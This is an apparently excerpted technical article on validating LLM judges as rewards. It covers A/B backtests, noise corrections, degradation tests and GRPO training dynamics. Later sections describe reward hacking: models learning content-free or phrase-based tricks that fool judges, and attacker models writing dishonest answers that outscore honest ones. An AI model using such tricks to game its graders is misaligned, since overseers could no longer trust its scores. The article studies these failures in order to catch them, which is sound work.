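The A/B results contain errors as well. If an agent resolves 76% of conversations, as Fin does now, a company needs about 29,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. In smaller tests, the worse version can easily score higher.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the true effects of different changes have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and each A/B test has a standard error of the same size. Even a judge that knew every true effect would match the direction of the measured result only about 75% of the time, and would have a 39% chance of matching at least 10 of 12 results.

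The obvious remedy is to backtest the judge only on statistically significant results. This leaves fewer tests, but one clear result is more useful than several that may be wrong. When Dooskin recalculated the significance of 336 results in the catalogue, 44% were not significant, and another 11% had no figures to check.

### Comparing the sizes of the changes

Counting directions ignores the size of each change. With enough past tests, a team can also measure how well the size of the change in the judge's score predicts the size of the change in the metric. In medicine, a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest, such as a blood test, is called a surrogate. A blood test may predict which patients will live longer without predicting which drugs will prolong their lives. Schultzberg makes the same distinction for judges, which can be good at telling good answers from bad ones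 but poor at predicting which product changes will help users.

The usual summary is $R^2$, here the share of the variation in true effects on the metric that the judge's true effects explain. It runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight line). The $R^2$ that a team calculates from its records is usually too low, because both measurements contain noise:

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2_{\text{true}}$$

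Here $\kappa_S$ is the share of the variation in the judge's measured effects that is real, and $\kappa_Y$ is the same share for the metric. (Neither is Cohen's kappa.) In Schultzberg's example they are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true $R^2$ of 0.6 appears as 0.24. A team that didn't correct for this might discard a good judge.

The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variation in each measurement, then recalculates $R^2$. It needs many past experiments to be accurate. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 experiments, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and noise as large as the real variation, the corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17. With only a dozen experiments, a team can do little more than count how often the judge and the A/B result moved in the same direction.

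Other errors make the relationship look stronger than it is. One arises when the judge scores conversations from the same users who are counted in the metric, because the errors in the two measurements are then correlated. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated $R^2$ from about 0.6 to 0.98. Spotify recommends running judges on the A/B test data itself, which is a sensible way to learn why a version won, but a backtest should use separate users for the judge and the metric.

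#### Which past tests the records contain

Teams often run A/B tests only on changes that looked good in an earlier check. If that check used the judge's score, the past tests include few changes that the judge scored low, so the scores cover a narrow range. The remaining variation can be smaller than the noise that the correction subtracts. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the calculation then gives an $R^2$ of 1 when the true figure is 0.6. A team avoids this problem if all its tests predate the judge and it uses every one of them, not just the ones people remember.

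Mixing different kinds of change can also create a relationship that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose that rewording a prompt barely affects either the judge's score or retention, while switching to a much better model raises both. The combined data would show a strong correlation, even if the judge couldn't tell a good rewording from a bad one. Schultzberg constructs a case in which $R^2$ is 0 within each of two groups and 0.81 when he combines them. In a loop like Shopify's, the judge has to compare successive versions of one model, which may differ only slightly. Correctly predicting the effect of switching to a far better model doesn't show that the judge can do this.

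#### A judge can be less accurate on one version

Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ between two models, and the same can happen with the two versions in an A/B test. Schultzberg gives an example in which the share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the control's good answers but only 87% of the variant's, perhaps because it dislikes their style, and wrongly passes 5% of the bad answers from both:

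| Version | Answers that are good | Answers the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 63% | 58.55% |
| Variant | 65% | 58.30% |

The judge's scores fall slightly even though quality has improved by two points. Scoring more conversations would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Expert labels on conversations from both versions would reveal the error, so some are worth collecting whenever the judge and the A/B result disagree.

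### When the metric rewards something else

The experiment's metric can also be misleading. Fin notes that a company can raise its resolution rate by making it harder to reach a human, which lowers customer satisfaction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite tradeoff at the bank Nubank, where handing difficult cases to people would raise satisfaction with the AI agent but reduce the share of requests it resolves. In either case, a judge that preferred the version that lost the experiment could be right.

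Behavioural metrics can miss real problems too. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that made search results worse at LinkedIn. By its judge's ratings, poor matches among the top ten results rose 40% in a week, but the closest behavioural metric, the ratio of jobs that users dismissed to jobs they applied for, hardly moved.

Someone should therefore read the conversations behind each disagreement before changing the judge. Fin has held back versions that clearly won on resolution rate because its judges found other problems, such as worse handoffs to human staff. But a team that looks for such problems only when the judge and the metric disagree can explain away any failure of the judge. It should examine agreements just as closely, or decide in advance which other metrics would invalidate a win. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm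 to secondary metrics such as session length or crash rates, which suggests how much these metrics matter.

Companies faced a version of this problem before LLM judges existed, because the results they care about most, such as retention, take a long time to measure. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses a company's past A/B tests to find the weighted combination of short-term metrics that best stands in for a long-term one. The same idea could set the weights of a judge's criteria. If completeness predicted retention in past tests and tone didn't, completeness would get more weight. But a dozen tests would be too few to estimate four weights reliably.

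*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this approach to tests large enough to measure the long-term result (the "north star") directly. It combines both measurements, giving the proxy more weight when its effects correlated strongly with the north star's in past experiments. A judge's score could be combined with an A/B result in the same way.

### What published comparisons have found

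Two of the most detailed public comparisons had weak results. In one, Schultzberg tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on 183 headline experiments from the media site Upworthy. The model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online metric was the share of people who clicked. The corrected $R^2$ was only 0.023. Most of the variation in both measurements was real, so noise wasn't the main reason for the weak result. The judge may have rated clarity well, but a headline that withholds the point can attract more clicks, so clarity was probably the wrong thing to score.

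Dooskin used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to predict, from screenshots, which of two web pages would win an A/B test. Across 330 tests, the kappa between its predictions and the actual results was 0.14. For the tests with significant results, kappa was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. A more expensive model did no better. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction, so a largely negative result is more credible than a positive one would have been.

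The judge may do better when it can decline to answer, but the evidence is weak. When Dooskin counted only the tests on which at least 80% of the judge's votes agreed, about half of the total, kappa on significant results rose to 0.31. But the interval ran from 0.03 to 0.56, and he had looked at several cutoffs. A later check required unanimous votes, which left the 33 tests described earlier. Kappa on those tests was −0.10, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

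Dooskin also asked 15 experienced practitioners to predict 50 of the tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, yet their average kappa with one another was 0.53. LLM judges that differed in model or prompt had kappas of 0.74 and 0.88 with each other but only about 0.2 with the results. If experts share mistakes like these, a judge calibrated to match the experts can pass every earlier check, and only the backtest will reveal the failure.

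Predicting sales from a screenshot is probably harder than judging whether a support agent answered a question, since in the second task the judge can read the answer and the data behind it. *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Netflix, 2026) reports more encouraging results on written text, with judges that score short summaries of Netflix shows. Expert writers agreed poorly when they used a scale from 1 to 4, but they agreed about 80% of the time after switching to pass/fail labels and holding eight rounds of discussion. Netflix then built a separate judge for each criterion, such as tone, clarity and precision.

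Netflix compared the judges' scores with two online metrics. Take fraction is how often people who see a title's synopsis start watching, and abandonment rate is how often they start but soon stop. Past A/B tests had shown that both are useful short-term signs of whether members will stay subscribed. Tracking abandonment guards against misleading synopses, which might persuade people to start a show they won't enjoy.

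Most shows have several synopses, so Netflix could compare synopses of the same show. Comparing different shows could mislead, because a popular show might have both better writing and more viewers even if the writing had no effect. Within each show, synopses with higher scores tended to have a higher take fraction and lower abandonment. Precision and clarity were especially predictive, and a weighted score combining all the criteria was also a useful predictor.

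This is good evidence that the judges measure something viewers care about, but Netflix acknowledges that it had no clean experimental variation in the scores. Two synopses of the same show can differ in more than quality. For example, the clearer one may also mention a famous actor. To isolate the effect of clarity, Netflix would need to change only the clarity of one synopsis and show each version to randomly chosen viewers.

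#### Netflix's explanation test

Netflix also ran an A/B test of the recommendation explanations that its judges filter. In a five-week test with tens of millions of members, Kong and colleagues compared mobile app users who saw explanations with users who saw none. Explanations produced relative increases of 0.2% in viewing of titles that members hadn't watched before and 0.3% in sessions in which someone found something to play. Both increases were statistically significant.

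The test shows that the feature helps, but it provides little evidence about the judges. Explanations might have produced the same gains without any filtering, or with judges that rejected them at random. Netflix could test the judges by adding a third group that sees unfiltered explanations. It could also show users a small random share of rejected explanations, excluding any that might be offensive, and check whether they do worse than accepted ones. Without a test like these, Netflix has no behavioural data on the explanations its judges reject. Kong and colleagues describe agreement with people as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to help users.

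Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between offline scores and online results at Nubank. Compared with earlier versions, their agent for card-delivery problems raised a customer-satisfaction score by 37 points and the share of requests resolved without a human by 29 percentage points. But Nubank A/B tests a version only if its offline scores hold steady or improve, so the results can't show how many versions the judge wrongly rejected. The selection problem described above may also affect the correlation.

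### Past tests don't include a model trained on the judge

Spotify recommends using judges to choose which changes to test, followed by an A/B test to confirm that the change helps users. A judge that passes a backtest is well suited to this, because the A/B test catches its mistakes. Relying on the score alone requires a much stronger relationship. Schultzberg calculates how many changes a team could decide without an A/B test if it accepted at most a 10% risk of being wrong about the direction of each:

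| True $R^2$ | Score gain needed to ship | Shipped without a test | Dropped without a test | Still need a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.9 points | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that effects follow a normal distribution and that the team knows the relationship exactly. Even with a strong relationship, most changes still need a test. Training with GRPO relies on the score far more heavily, because it makes a long series of small changes that can't each be A/B tested. A model that is updated every day will also have changed many times before a test of several weeks ends.

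The main limit of a backtest is that past A/B tests compare versions that people designed, usually before the judge existed. Engineers changed a prompt, a tool or a model because they expected the change to help users, so a higher judge score probably meant better answers. GRPO changes the model in whatever way raises that score, and the model may then produce answers unlike any in the past tests.

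LinkedIn's system is a partial exception because its search ranking learned from the judge. Le and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the judge's relevance scores and used it to choose jobs for email alerts. In two successive A/B tests, the judge's measure of poor matches fell by 29% and 51%, and LinkedIn's daily users rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. So training a system on a judge's scores can help users, or at least increase use of the product. But better matching also allowed LinkedIn to send more alerts, which may explain part of the increase. The ranking model also only chose among existing job adverts, whereas a model that writes its own answers has many more ways to get a high score it doesn't deserve.

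Schultzberg simulates what happens when a judge that used to predict outcomes well stops doing so for the changes it rates highest. The simulated team ships those changes without testing them, expecting at most 10% to fail to help users, but 31% fail once the judge's predictions get worse. The team still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but these results barely change, and monitoring them detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs. If the team also tests a random 40% of the highest-rated changes before shipping them, it detects the problem in 96% of runs.

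A loop like Shopify's could do the equivalent by regularly A/B testing newly trained versions against an older one, including the versions whose scores have risen the most. Each result would test the judge on a model trained on the judge's own scores, which the original backtest couldn't do.

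## Making output worse on purpose to see whether the score falls

A backtest depends on the A/B tests a company has already run, and many of those have unclear results. In a degradation test, the team creates a difference whose direction it already knows. Shopify makes one behaviour worse on purpose, either offline or on a carefully controlled slice of traffic, and checks whether the score for the matching criterion falls while the others stay roughly the same.

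With Shopify's four criteria, the simplest design has four degradations, each aimed at one criterion (Shopify has not published its own list, so these are illustrations):

| Degradation | Completeness | Execution | Response quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore part of the request | **Falls** | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Return a wrong result | Holds | **Falls** | Holds | Holds |
| Write unclearly | Holds | Holds | **Falls** | Holds |
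| Skip a safety check | Holds | Holds | Holds | **Falls** |

For the earlier request for last month's sales of one product, split by location and payment type, the team could leave out one split, fetch the figures for a product with a similar title, bury the figures in a rambling paragraph, or have the agent change a price without asking. Each change has to damage only the quality being tested. A query that crashes would be a poor choice for the second row, because the merchant would get no figures at all and completeness should fall too.

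*MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, specifies how each type of alteration should change the verdict. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder for a team to explain away a surprising result.

A judge that marks down anything unusual could pass every row, so the test also needs edits that shouldn't change the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should reverse the verdict with changes to formatting, wording and length that shouldn't affect it.

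### What the wrong patterns mean

If the matching score doesn't fall, the team should first check that the output got worse. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ran one customer-service agent in 12 configurations on tasks whose outcome a program could mostly check. Setting the agent's temperature to 1 instead of 0 barely changed its success rate (65% against 67%), so a judge whose score didn't change was correct. Only harsh limits on reply length, number of steps or number of errors broke the agent.

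The judge may also lack the evidence it needs. Bodhwani and colleagues used one judge that read the full record, including the task and the agent's tool calls, and scored whether the agent followed policy and solved the problem. Another judge read only the conversation and rated how satisfied a shopper would feel. Three people also rated satisfaction on a sample. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

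| Measure | Good configurations | Broken configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Judge with the full record | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Satisfaction judge | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Human satisfaction | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Neither the satisfaction judge nor the people reacted much to an agent that had almost stopped working. One configuration stopped every conversation after six steps and completed no tasks, yet the satisfaction judge scored it as high as any of the 12 configurations. The agent sounded helpful until the limit cut it off. The two judges had different instructions and different evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But a judge for Shopify's GraphQL agent would risk a similar error if it read only the final answer and not the query behind it.

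When all four scores fall together, the likely cause is a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the ratings of the others. Psychologists described this effect in human raters more than a century ago. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria separately in its main runs to avoid it. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) used 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one aspect of a text, and concluded that LLM judges seem to confuse the aspects. GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects also correlated with one another much more strongly than people's scores did.

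This distorts the reward. Under the earlier example weights (5 for a correct query, 3 for completeness and 1 for clarity), a correct answer in muddled prose should lose 1 point out of 13. If the judge also marks it as incorrect and incomplete, it loses 9, and training will emphasize style far more than the product team intended.

Sometimes the score falls on the wrong criterion. If the team fetches the wrong product's sales and the completeness score drops instead of the execution score, the anchors probably overlap, or the judge has misread them. The total still falls, so someone who looked only at the total would see nothing wrong. But the fault lowers the total by 3 points instead of 5, and engineers who read the separate scores will look for missing parts of answers when the real problem is in the queries.

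A judge's score can even rise when a response is made worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes an edit that pads a response with repeated sentences, which makes it longer and strictly worse. A judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length, and a model trained on its scores with GRPO would learn to pad its responses.

### Ways to do the damage

Editing finished outputs gives the most control. The team can delete a sentence or change a number and leave the rest of the answer as it was, so any change in the score beyond the judge's usual noise must come from that edit. Editing also takes little work, and no user sees the result. But edited answers can look artificial. A wrong total pasted into an otherwise correct record contradicts the data beside it, which makes the error easier to spot than one that came from a wrong query.

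Changing the system prompt produces more natural failures. For example, telling the model to answer only the first part of each request should lower completeness. But the model may not always obey, and it may change other things, such as the length of its answers. Similarly, removing an agent's tool for looking up product IDs may make it fall back on matching titles, which is one of the faults Toloka found in real conversations.

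Swapping in a weaker model is the easiest method but the least informative, because it usually makes several behaviours worse at once. All four scores may then fall because all four behaviours got worse, so the result can't reveal a halo effect. It's still a useful minimum test, since a judge that can't distinguish a much weaker model from the current one is unlikely to be useful as a reward.

#### Graded doses

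Large faults are easier to notice than small ones, so it helps to apply the same kind of damage at several strengths. *BabelJudge* has a severity setting that controls, for instance, what fraction of a response's final sentences to delete. For a merchant's request with four parts, the team could remove the answer to one part, then two, then three, and check that the completeness score falls each time.

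*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) tests a judge of drone photographs by degrading the images by increasing amounts and calculating the rank correlation between the severity of the damage and the average drop in score. A correlation of 1 means every increase in damage produced a larger drop. It doesn't measure how large the drops were, so a judge whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.89 to 0.88 as an answer became useless would still get a perfect result. The team should look at the size of the drops too.

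The small doses matter most for training, because the responses that GRPO compares are often close in quality. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared 25 configurations of ordinary agents. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one less than 1% of the time. When the gap was smaller, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time. These figures are for whole agents rather than single responses, but they show that a judge that reliably detects large differences may still misjudge small ones.

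### How many outputs the test needs

Suppose the judge passes 80% of normal outputs on completeness, and the team wants to detect a fall to 70%. With separate samples of normal and degraded outputs, the number needed in each is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, so:

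$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 290$$

The team therefore needs about 290 outputs per arm, or 580 in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in the judge's pass rate | Outputs per arm |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 80 |
| 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| 80% to 75% | About 1,090 |

These are falls in the judge's pass rate, which can be smaller than the falls in quality. The judge in the earlier correction example understates changes by about a third, so detecting a true fall of 10 points with it takes about 660 outputs per arm.

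Pairing reduces the sample size needed. The team can compare each output with its own counterpart if it edits existing outputs or replays the same requests through the normal and degraded systems. If 12% of outputs go from pass to fail and 2% go from fail to pass, the net fall is again 10 points, and about 110 pairs are enough to detect it.

If the team plants a serious error in every output, the judge should fail all of them. A small sample is enough to expose a bad judge but not to prove that a judge is very good, because one that catches 25 errors out of 25 could still have a true catch rate as low as 89%.

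Showing that the other criteria hold is harder. If a test finds no statistically significant fall, the sample may have been too small to detect one. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than 5 percentage points from a pass rate of 80%, the team needs about 1,000 outputs per arm, or fewer if the outputs are paired. The table also has 12 cells that should hold, so testing each at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, if the cells are independent. If a cell falls unexpectedly, the team should repeat the test on it before rewriting the rubric.

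### Degrading a live product

Web companies were making their products worse on purpose long before LLM judges existed. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, describes experiments in which Google delayed search results for some users and compared how often they searched with a control group. The experiments lasted four or six weeks:

| Added delay | Change in daily searches per user |
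|---|---|
| 50 ms | No measured effect |
| 100 ms | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | −0.29% or −0.30%, depending on when the delay occurred |
| 400 ms | −0.59% |

Longer delays did more harm, although the delays aren't perfectly comparable because they came at different points in loading the page. According to *The Cost of Latency*, Amazon ran similar tests in steps of 100 milliseconds, and a two-second delay at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reduced queries per user by 1.8%.

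A bug at Bing shows why one kind of degradation isn't enough to validate a metric. The bug gave users very poor search results, and queries per user rose by more than 10%, presumably because people had to search again (Kohavi, 2012). Revenue rose as well. Queries per user fell when pages were slow, so someone who had tested the metric only with delays might have concluded that the bug improved the product. Each important kind of failure therefore needs its own row in the table.

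The main advantage of testing a judge on live traffic is that the test can also show whether users react to the same fault. At the GraphQL agent's peak of 2,000 requests a minute, degrading 1% of traffic would supply 290 outputs for testing the judge in about 15 minutes. But measuring a change in retention would take far more merchants and several weeks, and some of those merchants would get bad answers throughout.

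The harm can also outlast the test. Brutlag found that users with the 400-millisecond delay searched less and less over the weeks, and still searched 0.21% less than the control group in the five weeks after the delay ended. A wrong sales figure could cost a merchant more than a slow page does, so offline tests are the better default. Tests from the safety row in particular belong on a test store with no real customers.

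Past bugs can provide some of the same information without new harm. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a collection of past Bing experiments that experts labelled as good or bad for users, including some with bugs known to have hurt users. Bing used this collection to check proposed metrics. A team could similarly check a new judge by having it score conversations from a week when a known bug was live and from the week before. The requests may differ between the two weeks, so the comparison is less controlled than a planned test.

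### How many planted errors judges miss

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its own answers in specific ways, such as swapping a name, reversing a fact or miscalculating a sum. After human checking, 1,884 answers had a real fault and 516 had harmless changes. On average, the judges missed the fault more than half the time.

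The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge when no reference answer was given, missed an error. A miss means that the damaged answer got the same score as the original if the judge had no reference, or full marks if it had one.

| | Score with explanation | With a rubric | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing errors missed | 57% | 85% | 26% |
| Factual errors missed | 54% | 73% | 11% |
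| Ignored instructions missed | 57% | 80% | 49% |
| Reasoning errors missed | 25% | 33% | 4% |
| Harmless changes left unpunished | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The rubric made the judge miss more faults. The last row suggests that it mostly made the scores less likely to change at all. Without the rubric, the judge changed its score for 43% of the answers with writing errors, but also for 29% of those with harmless changes, so some of its apparent sensitivity was noise. The rubric's scale also had only three points, which left little room to penalise a small fault, and widening it to five helped slightly.

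Harmless rewrites also showed that Llama 3 70B, when given a reference answer, withheld full marks from almost everything. It gave full marks to at most 5% of the damaged answers in any category, which looked excellent on its own, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. Doddapaneni and colleagues also found cases where a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged. A team that read only the explanations would think such a judge was working, but GRPO uses only the score, so the error would have no effect on training.

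These were judges from 2024, and current frontier models should do better, but small judges can still be poor. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote 493 pairs of responses, each with one response that satisfied a criterion and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B, a judge with 7 billion parameters, judged both responses correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. It gave both the same verdict in 44.4% and got both wrong in 17.8%. Such errors are a risk when a small judge is used to save money on the millions of scores that training needs.

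Netflix's collection of labelled explanations contains more realistic planted errors. Kong and colleagues had writing experts compose bad explanations that neither random sampling nor a language model could reliably supply, and record the fault in each. Researchers can therefore check whether the judge rejected an explanation for that fault or for some other reason. They can also measure how often the judge catches each type of fault, which would reveal weaknesses that can't be seen in an overall rate, but Netflix hasn't published results broken down by type.

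### Requests with no good answer

The tests so far make an answer worse and rely on the rubric being right. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the rubric itself, using 169 tasks that push the model toward a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. The honest response is to explain why there is no answer.

In one task, the user demands a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents include no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, reasoning that the lack of trials meant the probability was zero. A response that gave that figure scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

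Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of these tasks. For each rubric, an attacking model tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. The attacker never succeeded on those 45 when the rubrics followed a prepared statement of what the evidence did and didn't allow, but the 11 models had a much harder job because they hadn't seen that statement. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the attacker's success rate, but it remained at least 22% for each model.

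The exact rates are uncertain because another model classified the answers as honest or dishonest. Changing only that model raised the success rate on one set of 45 answers from 33% to 76% or 67%, depending on the replacement.

Merchants also ask questions that the store's data can't answer, such as how many sales they lost to a competitor last month. A rubric that penalises every refusal would reward an invented number. The example anchors avoid this by penalising the agent only for declining a request it could have met. A team can test whether the judge applies that distinction by giving it one honest refusal and one invented figure. The test also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a judge that rewards every refusal would pass. Qin and colleagues include 48 for this purpose.

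### Faults that nobody thought to plant

A judge can do well on planted faults and still miss natural ones. Bodhwani and colleagues also tried a simple check of whether each conversation ran to its end. On the 12 configurations of their degraded agent, the check tracked the true success rate slightly better than the judge (a rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.80), because the damage mostly cut conversations short. On the 25 ordinary agents, 96.5% of failures came in conversations that ended normally, so the check's correlation fell to 0.51, while the judge's was 0.94. *Litmus* (2026) therefore reports both how a metric responds to corrupted outputs and how well it tracks quality in real ones.

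Training makes this harder, because the model can find faults that appear neither in the team's table nor in past conversations. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges gave credit to answers with no content. The researchers discovered the problem when a model in training had begun to produce such answers, which few product teams would think to plant. Passing a degradation test shows that the judge detects the faults the test's designers chose, but not whether it would detect others that a model finds during training. Researchers can study this by planting a bias in the judge instead of an error in the answer.

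## Why high agreement does not guarantee a good reward

The tests described so far count each of a judge's mistakes once. In training, the harm from a mistake depends on how the model changes in response to it, which kappa and similar agreement statistics don't measure.

### Training multiplies rare errors

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are bad but pass the judge because they use a trick, such as claiming to have double-checked every figure. The judge grades the other 99% correctly, and half of those are good. Its accuracy is then 99%, and its kappa with experts who make no mistakes is 0.98. A random sample of 25 responses has a 78% chance of not including the trick.

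Now suppose that each round of training makes the two kinds of response more or less common in proportion to their average reward. Trick responses always score 1 and ordinary ones average 0.5, so the ratio between them doubles every round, from 1:99 at the start to 128:99 after seven rounds:

| Round | Responses with the trick | Mean score | True quality | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
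| 0 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 93% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 76% |
| 7 | 56% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 44% |

The judge never changes, but its accuracy on the model's output falls from 99% to 44%. A team that watched only the mean score would see it rise steadily.

This illustration assumes that ordinary responses do not improve. If training removed every failing ordinary response in the first round, the trick's share would reach only 2%. All the remaining responses would then pass, so training would have nothing left to reinforce. Rare judge errors are therefore most dangerous on requests that the model can't learn to handle properly, because the trick is then the only way to score higher.

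Real training also spreads rare behaviour more slowly at first. *Rate or Fate?* compares GRPO to natural selection, in which types that do better than average become more common. In its equations, a rare type's growth depends on the square of its share, so going from 1% to 2% takes about eight times as long as going from 10% to 20%. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model that errors confined to rare responses have almost no effect within a limited training time. But the share that counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the proof is less reassuring for a model that a company retrains every day.

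Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the idea in training runs. They used a variant of GRPO to teach small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer. Then they altered the checker so that it passed any response containing a chosen phrase. In one set of runs they tried many phrases, each of which had appeared in 5–15% of the model's responses before training. The result depended on how common the phrase was and on whether it tended to accompany right answers. To measure how well a phrase tracked right answers, they averaged the advantages that a correct checker would have given the responses containing it. A positive average means those responses were right more often than the others.

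Some phrases made any response that contained them pass. When common phrases of this kind accompanied wrong answers, accuracy collapsed. Rarer phrases that accompanied wrong answers faded away, because the model was also learning to do the sums and so produced fewer of those answers. Rare phrases that accompanied right answers spread, and accuracy then stalled below its normal level. A phrase can therefore stop a model from improving even if it does no harm itself, because once every response contains it, every response passes and the scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

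### GRPO learns only from differences within a prompt

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of answers to easy and hard requests, and experts rate 90% of the easy-request answers and 10% of the hard-request answers as good. A judge that passes every answer to an easy request and fails every answer to a hard one agrees with the experts 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.8. It is useless as a reward for GRPO because it gives every response to the same request the same score, and GRPO learns from differences between those scores.

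Real judges are less extreme, but their scores also mix these two kinds of information. The score of response *i* to prompt *x* has two parts:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average score for the prompt, and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is how far this response's score is above or below that average. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ affects training, but agreement figures usually reflect both terms.

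*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, which left only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and it gave both responses the same score in 67% of comparisons. Choosing its top-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

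Landesberg tested selection, not training, and his responses came from more than one model or system prompt. GRPO compares responses from a single model, which may be even harder to tell apart. When the judge compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one separately, ties fell from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible improvement that selection achieved rose from 21% to 61%. In 500 of those pairs, one response was deliberately unhelpful, which made them easy to judge. Direct comparison also requires more judgments: comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons, while scoring them separately takes eight scores.

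Checking a judge for this weakness requires expert labels on several responses to the same request. A random sample of live traffic usually has only one response per request, so a team like Shopify's could calibrate its judge to a high kappa without learning whether the judge can rank the responses in a GRPO group.

#### Reward variance

Even a judge that ranks every response correctly can be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread across the responses that the current model is likely to write to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to improve the model by a given amount is at least proportional to:

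$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are good. One judge scores good responses 0.9 and bad ones 0.1. A second judge scores good responses 0.51 and bad ones 0.49, because it uses the rest of its scale to separate easy prompts from hard ones. Both judges rank every good response above every bad one, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first judge and 0.0001 for the second, so the minimum training time is about 12 times as long with the second judge.

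Razin and colleagues prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect scores varied more.

The proof doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the two judges in the example would produce identical advantages. But Razin and colleagues report that the proof's implications hold for GRPO in practice. One likely reason is that noise can easily hide a gap of 0.02 but not one of 0.8.

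Reward variance also depends on the model being trained. A judge that gives clearly different scores to a weak model's responses may give nearly equal scores to a stronger model's. In continual learning, the judge's training signal could therefore become much weaker as the model improves, even if the judge's accuracy does not fall.

#### Errors that help

Some wrong scores speed up learning. Shang and colleagues prove that a model can get stuck for a long time on mediocre responses if it writes them more often than the best ones. Scoring the mediocre responses lower than they deserve can prevent this. Under the example weights used earlier, a correct and clear but incomplete answer scores 0.77. A model that writes many such answers and very few complete ones could get stuck at 0.77. Removing the partial credit could prevent this, but it would leave the model with little to learn from if complete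 answers were extremely rare.

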